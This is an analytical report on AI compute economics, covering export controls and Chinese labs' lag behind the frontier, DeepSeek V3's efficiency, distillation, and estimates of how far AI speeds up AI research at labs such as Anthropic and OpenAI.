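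*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting compute to the two companies. Musk had sidelined Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, and warned his engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips. He also warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than using it to develop new AI.

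xAI can evidently still get chips, since SpaceX also planned to have more than a million in operation by the end of 2026. What it seems to lack is a use for them as valuable as Anthropic's, so researchers, methods or customers may limit it more than compute does.

### What a new entrant needs

The figures in earlier sections give a rough estimate of the cost of a credible attempt at the frontier. A final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the upper limit on what most of Anthropic's 2026 models could have used, costs about $190 million. At the three companies with usable figures, final runs took between a tenth and a fifth of R&D compute. If the same share applies, a developer needs $1 billion to $2 billion for R&D compute before serving any customers.

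Reflection AI, an American start-up, has committed about that much. It will pay SpaceX $150 million a month until 2029, or $1.8 billion a year (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). At October's H100 transaction prices, this would pay for about 75,000 H100s running around the clock. That is a large cluster for a young company, but Anthropic was spending more than twenty times as much.

Few independent companies can raise such sums, and several have given up trying. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection, Amazon those of Adept, and Google those of Character.AI, and all three start-ups moved away from training their own frontier models. xAI has joined a larger company and now rents computing capacity to its competitors.

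Europe's only presence in the leading group is the London part of Google DeepMind, which uses Google's chips. Mistral Medium 3, released by the French developer Mistral in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points below a model OpenAI had released the month before. A Swiss public consortium with a different aim trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything, including the data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

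A developer that follows the leading labs can build a good model for much less, perhaps a tenth of what it costs to build the best one. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent only about $140 million to $220 million on R&D compute in a year, yet Z.ai's models have at times led all other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Money for chips isn't enough to put a lab at the frontier. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, and in December 2026 it released Ergo, the best American open-weight model. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier and about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model.

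### Export controls as a natural experiment

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its most powerful AI chips to China. The ban resembles an experiment in which one group of labs loses access to the chips and another keeps it, because American officials didn't choose the date or the target based on how good any lab's researchers were. If compute is decisive, the Chinese labs should have fallen further and further behind.

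The US restrictions on chip sales to China have serious flaws as an experiment. They kept changing. Nvidia at first sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections between chips, until Washington banned that too in October 2023. Nvidia then sold a weaker chip, the H20, which the government blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much better H200. The Chinese and American labs also influenced each other, because Chinese labs could read American papers and buy access to American models. And Chinese labs could keep using the chips they had bought before each rule took effect.

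Differences in budget also complicate the comparison. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies with such small budgets would have had far fewer chips than Anthropic even without export controls. The controls probably mattered more to Alibaba and other large Chinese companies, which could have afforded the chips Nvidia wasn't allowed to sell them.

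Leaders of the affected labs say the shortage is real. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tang Jie of Z.ai said early in 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening". Lab leaders have an obvious reason to blame chips for their difficulties, but a company courting investors would normally rather say it is catching up, so Tang's remark deserves some weight.

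### How DeepSeek trained V3 with so little compute

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, is the usual example of what a lab can do with restricted chips. DeepSeek trained it on H800s with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, such a run costs about $6 million, excluding all earlier experiments.

Most of V3's tenfold saving over Meta's Llama 3 405B came from its overall design. Llama 3 405B uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses about 37 billion. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small networks, only a few of which process any one token. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the difference in parameters used per token alone accounts for a factor of eleven.

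Such a design is hard to train well, and Epoch AI names three innovations that helped DeepSeek to do so:

- *Shared experts.* Some of the small networks process every token. They learn what all texts have in common, such as grammar, so that the others can specialise.
- *Load balancing without an auxiliary loss.* If the model sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck. Developers usually penalise imbalance during training, which makes the model slightly worse at its real task. DeepSeek instead nudges each expert's chance of selection up or down according to how busy it has been.
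- *Multi-head latent attention.* DeepSeek compresses the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps while writing, which saves memory and makes long texts cheaper to process.

DeepSeek's engineers also had the chips exchange data while calculating, to lose less time to the H800's slow connections. That technique looks like a direct response to the export controls, whereas the three innovations above are useful on any chips.

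DeepSeek's tenfold saving in compute was relative to Llama, and would have been much smaller relative to the best practice of late 2024. Meta had chosen a simpler design for Llama that uses more compute, although Google researchers had introduced mixtures of experts into language models years earlier. Epoch AI regards V3 as one more example of a long trend toward greater efficiency.

Nor is there much sign that shortage has made Chinese labs more efficient in general. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates how well each developer turns training compute into performance, compared with small developers. One can work out the following multiples from its regression:

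| Chinese developers | Multiple | American developers | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | Meta | 4.8 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Google | 6 |
| 01.AI | 23 | Anthropic | 9 |
| | | OpenAI | 10 |
| | | xAI | 13 |
| | | Microsoft | 60 |

DeepSeek ranks last, though these are averages over all of a developer's models, including old and small ones, and the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to rank. Still, if scarcity reliably led labs to use compute better, the labs with fewer chips (left-hand column) should have the higher numbers.

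### How far behind the followers are

Analysts usually measure a follower's lag by finding the date on which some leading model first reached the follower's present score. The answers for Chinese and open-weight models run from six weeks to eight months:

| Source | Models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
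| Epoch AI | Open-weight, from January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 16 benchmarks, some unpublished | 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
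| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the American government's testers chose their benchmarks before they saw any results. V4 looked about as good as models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, but on the testers' selection it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. It scored 90 per cent against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a well-known set of science questions, but 44 per cent against 60 on an unpublished programming test. Developers can train for a benchmark they have seen, so the eight-month lag is more believable.

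Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also finds a longer lag in hacking than the index of general capability shows. scaling01 notes that Moonshot's own list of 35 results for Kimi K3 included many tests of vision and agents, but no serious mathematics. Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on a difficult mathematics benchmark. However, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich, which DeepSeek's R1 could not do in early 2025. The paper also warns that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of tests gives a distorted history of the gap.

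It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up. Epoch AI raised its estimate of their average lag from three months to four, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening since October 2025. Raschka finds that the lag on the day of release was 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, so the decline across these three Chinese releases is weak evidence that the lag is shrinking.

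All these figures describe the past. scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would take eleven months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The actual wait may have been closer to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and the earlier Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. However, the two analysts used different indexes. The leading labs may be further ahead than these comparisons suggest, since they can use models privately before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement.

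### What a few months are worth in compute

A lag of a few months sounds small, and one might conclude that the shortage of chips has hardly mattered. Whether that follows depends on how fast the frontier moves. Suppose that leader and follower have the same methods and that both increase their training compute by a factor of *c* and their training efficiency by a factor of *A* each year. If the leader has *G* times as much compute, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

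lag in years = ln *G* ÷ ln(*c* × *A*)

With compute growing fivefold a year, the trend in frontier training runs since 2020, the formula gives these lags:

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if efficiency triples each year | Lag if efficiency rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 7 months |
| 30-fold | 15 months | 10 months |

A tenfold advantage in chips thus gives a lead of only seven to ten months, even if capability depends only on effective compute. Two real cases come fairly close to the formula's predictions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about four times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which trailed the frontier by about five months, within the predicted range of four and a half to six and a half. GPT-5 took an estimated sixteen times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which trailed by about seven months,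 somewhat less than the predicted eight to twelve.

The fit isn't proof, because the growth rates are uncertain and there are only two models. Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP makes it conceivable that frontier training runs have nearly stopped growing. In that case, a tenfold compute advantage should give a lead of one to two years, and the followers are doing much better than the formula predicts. But the calculation does show how two seemingly contradictory views can be compatible. People who say that scarcity delays followers and people who say that it barely matters may be describing the same lag, with one group measuring it in compute and the other in months.

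### Why followers do better than their compute predicts

Epoch AI has examined three ways a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute might keep up. It asks whether each method helps that lab more than its rival, because one that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged.

The poorer lab could invent better methods. Shortage gives it a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and it has less to lose if a run fails. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's view that Chinese firms take a leaner path than American ones. But testing ideas takes compute too, and richer labs can pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer and reasoning models, probably the most important advances, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes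 that invention is more likely to favour the richer labs.

A lab with fewer chips could also copy the leaders' methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs followed within months, and DeepSeek's R1 may have needed a tenth of the compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Leaders also copy followers, and DeepSeek makes that easy by publishing its methods.

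The last way is to train on the output of the leaders' models, which Epoch AI considers the most powerful of the three. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a mathematics test where R1 scored 97 per cent, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 94 and the 7-billion version scored 93. On graduate-level science questions, which need broader knowledge, they scored 62 and 49 per cent against R1's 72. So a small model can learn almost all of a narrow skill but only part of a broad one. The amount of text needed is modest, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

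Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. By the formula above, a threefold saving would cut the lag caused by a tenfold compute shortage from 7–10 months to 4–5 months, which is close to the lag of open-weight models on Epoch AI's index. Relying on distillation would also make the followers dependent on the leaders, who could slow them down by withholding their best models.

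Chinese labs may also have more compute than they appear to, because they can rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and some buyers have smuggled them. If a lab has many such chips, its small lag would be weak evidence about whether compute matters. Hidden chips can't explain V3's low training compute, which anyone can calculate from the model's published size and data, but they could explain how DeepSeek had enough compute for the experiments that led to V3. They are a less likely explanation at MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their compute spending to investors.

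I think copying and distillation explain more of the followers' success than ingenuity forced by chip shortages does, and unreported chips may explain an unknown part of the rest. We can't tell how much each factor mattered from the export controls alone, because every Chinese lab had access to American methods.

### If the followers had more chips

If scarce compute holds followers back, their lag should grow as American labs fill new data centres that Chinese labs can't match. If methods matter most and spread quickly, the lag should stay at a few months however many chips the leaders buy. Epoch AI said in April 2026 that the gap in compute was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was less sure about the longer run, when China may make better chips of its own.

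Anthropic's compute spending has quadrupled each year, and the measured lag has barely changed. That favours the second reading somewhat, but nobody outside Moonshot or DeepSeek knows how much those companies' compute grew in 2026. If it also quadrupled, the ratio of the leaders' compute to the followers' stayed the same, and we would expect a nearly unchanged lag under either reading.

Even a short lead can be worth a great deal. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within about twelve weeks, so a follower that arrives three months late misses much of the most lucrative business.

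## Studies of whether AI research itself needs more compute

Other labs can copy a more efficient training method, but the lab that discovers it needs compute, because its researchers have to train a few models to find out whether the method works. Labs already spend several times as much on experiments and other development work as on final training runs.

If a lab could keep finding better methods with its existing chips by adding researchers or AI agents, efficiency gains could substitute for additional chips indefinitely. But if new discoveries need more or larger experiments, the yearly efficiency gain will shrink once the supply of chips stops growing. A chip shortage would then prevent the algorithmic discoveries that people expect to make up for it.

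### Researchers and chips as inputs

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. In AI research the main inputs are labour *L*, from people or from AI, and the compute *C* that runs experiments. If both matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research effort *F* is

*F* = (½ × *C*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

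Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. When labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs uses about *σ* per cent more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose that AI agents multiply a lab's research labour while its chips stay the same:

| Research labour | Research effort if *σ* = 2 | Research effort if *σ* = 0.5 |
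|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

In the middle column, the extra researchers make up for the shortage of chips, perhaps by planning each experiment more carefully. In the right-hand column, they mostly wait for machines, and no amount of labour can more than double the lab's effort. In the borderline case, where *σ* is 1, ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the effort.

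Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that this ceiling also determines whether efficiency gains can sustain themselves. They assume that the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

where *θ* is a constant, *φ* describes whether discoveries become easier or harder as algorithms improve, and *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Now suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms. With a fixed stock of chips, this loop can speed up without limit if *σ* is above 1 and *φ* + *λ* is also above 1. Whitfill and Wu think the second condition may hold, though the evidence is mixed.

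If *σ* is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling. The loop then speeds up only if *φ* is above 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers would then also have made faster and faster progress. If *φ* is below 1, the yearly percentage gain shrinks until the lab gets more chips.

### Opposite results from the same four labs

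To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one lab in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using. Their reasoning was that a lab shifts towards whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals *σ*:

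ln(*C*/*L*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *w* is the wage and *r* the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and labs came to use far more of it per employee. The estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which means that when the relative wage doubled, labs used about six times as much compute per employee. On this measure, chips and researchers are strong substitutes.

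The second version measures compute by the number of experiments it could pay for at close to the scale of a frontier model:

number of experiments = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor *x* reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, *x* is 1,000. If the price of compute halves while frontier models come to need five times as much of it, a test at a fixed fraction of frontier scale costs 2.5 times as much. Over the decade, the cost of near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages, although each operation became cheaper. With this version, the estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

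Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | *σ*, raw compute | *σ*, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices adjusted | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

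They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but with adjusted compute prices the raw-compute estimate drops below 1, where the inputs are complements.

A more basic problem with the second column is that labs don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute is therefore part of both the explanatory variables and the outcome in the second regression. The regression can only show whether headcount followed relative prices after accounting for training compute, and it has no independent information about how many experiments labs ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time. The first column is safer, but compute got cheaper over these years while labs scaled up for many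 other reasons, and with only 27 observations it is easy to confuse the effects of the two.

The study is more useful for showing what the answer depends on. If small experiments predict results in large models, researchers need only raw compute, which gets cheaper every year. If they have to test ideas near full scale, the price of an experiment rises with each generation of models. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, which suggests that at least some of the most valuable discoveries look unimpressive in small tests.

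### From faster engineers to faster progress

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that AI tools were helping engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times as fast would. Yet in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) he put the resulting speedup in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, better algorithms also require compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms.

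Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives the arithmetic. Greenblatt takes algorithmic progress to be proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, the model that Tadepalli later borrowed, and attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to scaling up training compute. If everyone at a lab worked four times as fast with the same chips, algorithms would improve 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast, and AI as a whole

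⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. They would change the result a good deal:

| Exponent on labour | Overall progress if labour is four times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

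The labour speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code of equal quality would make researchers more than twice as productive under every model he tried. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Greenblatt guessed that the figure for the company was about 1.55 times. He thinks people overestimate the gain because they have moved to tasks that AI does well, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

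Experiments can avoid that bias by giving everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models save labour on a well-defined task, but it doesn't show how much faster a lab discovers new training methods, especially if its researchers spend much of their time waiting for results.

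### What METR found at Anthropic

In November METR reported a much larger acceleration than Greenblatt had expected. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to list its shares, and METR takes no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

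METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The rate of improvement on the company's capabilities index rose 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. The index covers well-specified tasks, so progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

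METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Neither finding settles whether research needs more chips. Compute for experiments is separate from training compute and may have grown faster than before. A company that can quadruple its compute spending every year may also have enough chips for research, even if research depends heavily on them. Not every lab could do this while chip factories are full.

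The public version lacks the evidence that would help most, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, the details of possible bottlenecks, forecasts, and key intermediate measures. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the dispute. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

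*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses METR's main estimate to estimate the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Doubling overall progress through better algorithms alone would require finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

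Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. If Anthropic instead increased that compute in proportion to the extra labour, a two- to threefold rise in both would have been enough at first. The same public estimate is therefore consistent with researchers being three times as productive with many more chips, or ten times as productive without the extra chips.

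Tadepalli thinks the extra chips explain much of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the breakdown. If labour and R&D compute rise by the same factor, Greenblatt's exponents imply that AI labour accounts for 55 per cent of the combined effect and compute for 45 per cent. Applying this split to the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI gives 44 per cent for AI labour and 36 per cent for compute, with the remaining 20 per cent from other causes.

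The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could buy each additional chip at the same price. If the cost of another chip rose 2.5-fold every time Anthropic doubled its research compute, it would add far fewer chips, and AI labour would account for about 80 per cent of the combined effect of AI labour and added chips, instead of 55 per cent. Rental prices recorded in 2026 rose much less than that. But when Anthropic moves a chip from serving customers to research, it also loses the revenue from those customers, so the rental price may understate the chip's cost.

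Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute, because the chips became worth adding only once AI could generate enough ideas to test. In that case, the disagreement is partly about whether to attribute those effects to AI or to compute. Either way, AI would have increased Anthropic's demand for chips.

### Whether cheap AI researchers make chips scarcer

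According to Barlark, one Anthropic employee told METR in an interview that people can now "spam 10 ideas" to see which works, and another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". When the code for an experiment took a week to write, many ideas never reached the stage of using compute. If an agent can write that code in an hour, the same researchers can run more experiments and use far more compute.

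OpenAI's figures show a similar change. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the increase coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI's researchers also had much more compute, so the figures don't show whether the increase came from the agents or the extra compute.

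The agents also need chips to run. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At October's transaction price, $600 would rent about nine H100s for 24 hours, not including any chips used for experiments the agents start.

Even so, cheaper research labour does not have to make chips scarcer. It makes each chip more productive in research, because there are more ideas to test on it, but it also produces more progress, and further progress may be worth less to the lab. Let *e* be the price elasticity of the lab's demand for progress, or how many per cent more it would want if progress became 1 per cent cheaper. With the number of chips unchanged, the value of one more chip to research is then proportional to

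*F*^(1/*σ* − 1/*e*)

More labour raises *F*, so it makes chips scarcer if *e* is greater than *σ* and less scarce if *e* is smaller. For a tenfold increase in research labour, the value of another chip changes by these factors:

| Elasticity of demand for progress, *e* | If *σ* = 0.5 | If *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

In Tadepalli's model, *σ* is 1 and every unit of progress is equally valuable, so *e* is effectively infinite and chips always become scarcer. If a lab valued progress logarithmically, with an *e* of 1, AI researchers would not change its demand for chips in the same model. Competition probably keeps *e* high, because a lab slightly ahead of its rivals can win many of their customers.

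The case for scarcity becomes stronger as AI does more of the research. A lab with human researchers has two scarce inputs, people and chips. If AI did all the research, chips would run the researchers as well as their experiments. Doubling the lab's chips would then double its research effort whatever the value of *σ*, which would affect only how the lab divided chips between researchers and experiments. The lab could no longer make up for a shortage of chips by hiring people. Better algorithms would let it run more AI researchers on each chip, but would not by themselves increase the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. They reduce the compute needed for the test run and the frontier model by the same proportion, and the lab can use the compute saved on the frontier model to build a more capable one, which needs larger tests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*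 leaves experiments out of its model of AI research by AI, but acknowledges that a lack of compute for them could hold back progress.

The reply is that good researchers also predict which ideas will fail, stop hopeless runs early and design small tests that answer the question. Whitfill and Wu represent this ability as the factor *x* in the second version of their model. They hold it constant because they assume AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. If AI researchers could learn as much from a test one-tenth the size, *x* would rise tenfold and the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments. A lab could also save compute by giving a larger share of it to its best researchers, whose experiments are more likely to succeed.

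So far there is more evidence that agents add experiments than that they choose better ones. According to eWeek, agents at OpenAI mainly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed research infrastructure and monitored runs, and did little high-level planning. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Some of the agents' routine work saves compute. For example, an agent that notices a broken run at night frees the run's chips before morning, but such savings are limited by how much compute the lab was wasting.

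AI agents that do research could also miss the discoveries that matter most at large scale if they save chips by running small experiments. METR (2026) warned in July that agents may find good solutions to textbook or toy problems without being able to contribute to highly optimised frontier algorithms. Over the next year or two, these agents therefore seem more likely to raise a lab's demand for chips than to lower it. That could change once they become good at judging which experiments are worth running.

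### Evidence that would separate the two

The number of experiments per researcher, which OpenAI tracks, would rise whether AI mainly adds ideas or helps choose better experiments. More useful measures are the size of experiments relative to a frontier training run and the compute a lab uses for each improvement it adopts. If AI mainly adds ideas, a smaller share of experiments should succeed and compute per adopted improvement should stay the same or rise, whereas choosing experiments better should lower it. A rise would be ambiguous, since discoveries may be getting harder anyway, but a fall during a year of rapid automation would be strong evidence that AI is choosing experiments better.

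A randomised trial could measure *σ* more directly. METR's pilot varied only the model that participants used. Researchers could also vary the number of chips, giving each team either the newer or the older model and either many chips or few. The newer model should raise output by a larger percentage in teams with many chips if labour and compute are complements, and in teams with few if they are substitutes. The tasks would have to involve real experiments that take days, because the number of chips would hardly affect a team that never had to wait for results. Whitfill and Wu say they plan trials to estimate the elasticity.

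Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how they divide their compute and how much of their research AI performs. These figures would show whether experiments use a growing share of compute as research becomes automated, but not what labs learn from those experiments. To measure that, a lab would have to compare the gain it predicted from each small experiment with the gain in the full-size model. If those predictions become more accurate as AI takes over the research, labs can learn more from small experiments and need fewer large ones.

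## Forecasting models: what efficiency and scarcity do to compute projections

Most forecasters extend the trend in the largest training runs, without waiting for a measurement of how far research depends on chips. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Higher spending and better hardware roughly account for that rate. The cost of a frontier run has risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, which together give 5.2-fold growth.

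If the largest training run at the end of 2026 took 10²⁷ FLOP, the trend of fivefold growth a year would give 6 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. But recent estimates are below the trend. The highest figure in Epoch AI's database is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Our World in Data. Grok 4, released fourteen months earlier, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, so the increase was only 1.7-fold a year. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of more than 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026.

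Two models can't overturn a six-year trend, particularly as xAI may have used an unusual amount of compute for Grok 4. Missing data is a larger problem. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI uses a developer's own compute figure if there is one and otherwise estimates it, for example from chip-hours. About half of the 1,102 notable models have no figure at all, and many of those are the newest leading models. The trend therefore depends increasingly on labs that disclose something or whose data centres outsiders can count.

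Extrapolation also assumes that a lab trains on as much compute as it can get. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP while its spending on compute quadrupled, so it at least partly chose the size of its training runs. A lab that sizes its models by what customers will pay to run them could keep its final training runs the same size for years even with spare chips, and the flat trend would not then be a sign of scarcity.

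A single disclosure can change a forecast substantially. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov cut his guess from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. He also switched from 8-bit to 16-bit operations, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of four equals about ten months of growth.

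### Longer lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of each lab's compute would soon slow, even if investors remained keen. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to expand in steps and look at the returns from each before paying for the next. (An economic model called GATE finds that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI at once, a result Epoch AI calls dubious.) The trouble is that each step takes longer than the last:

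| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
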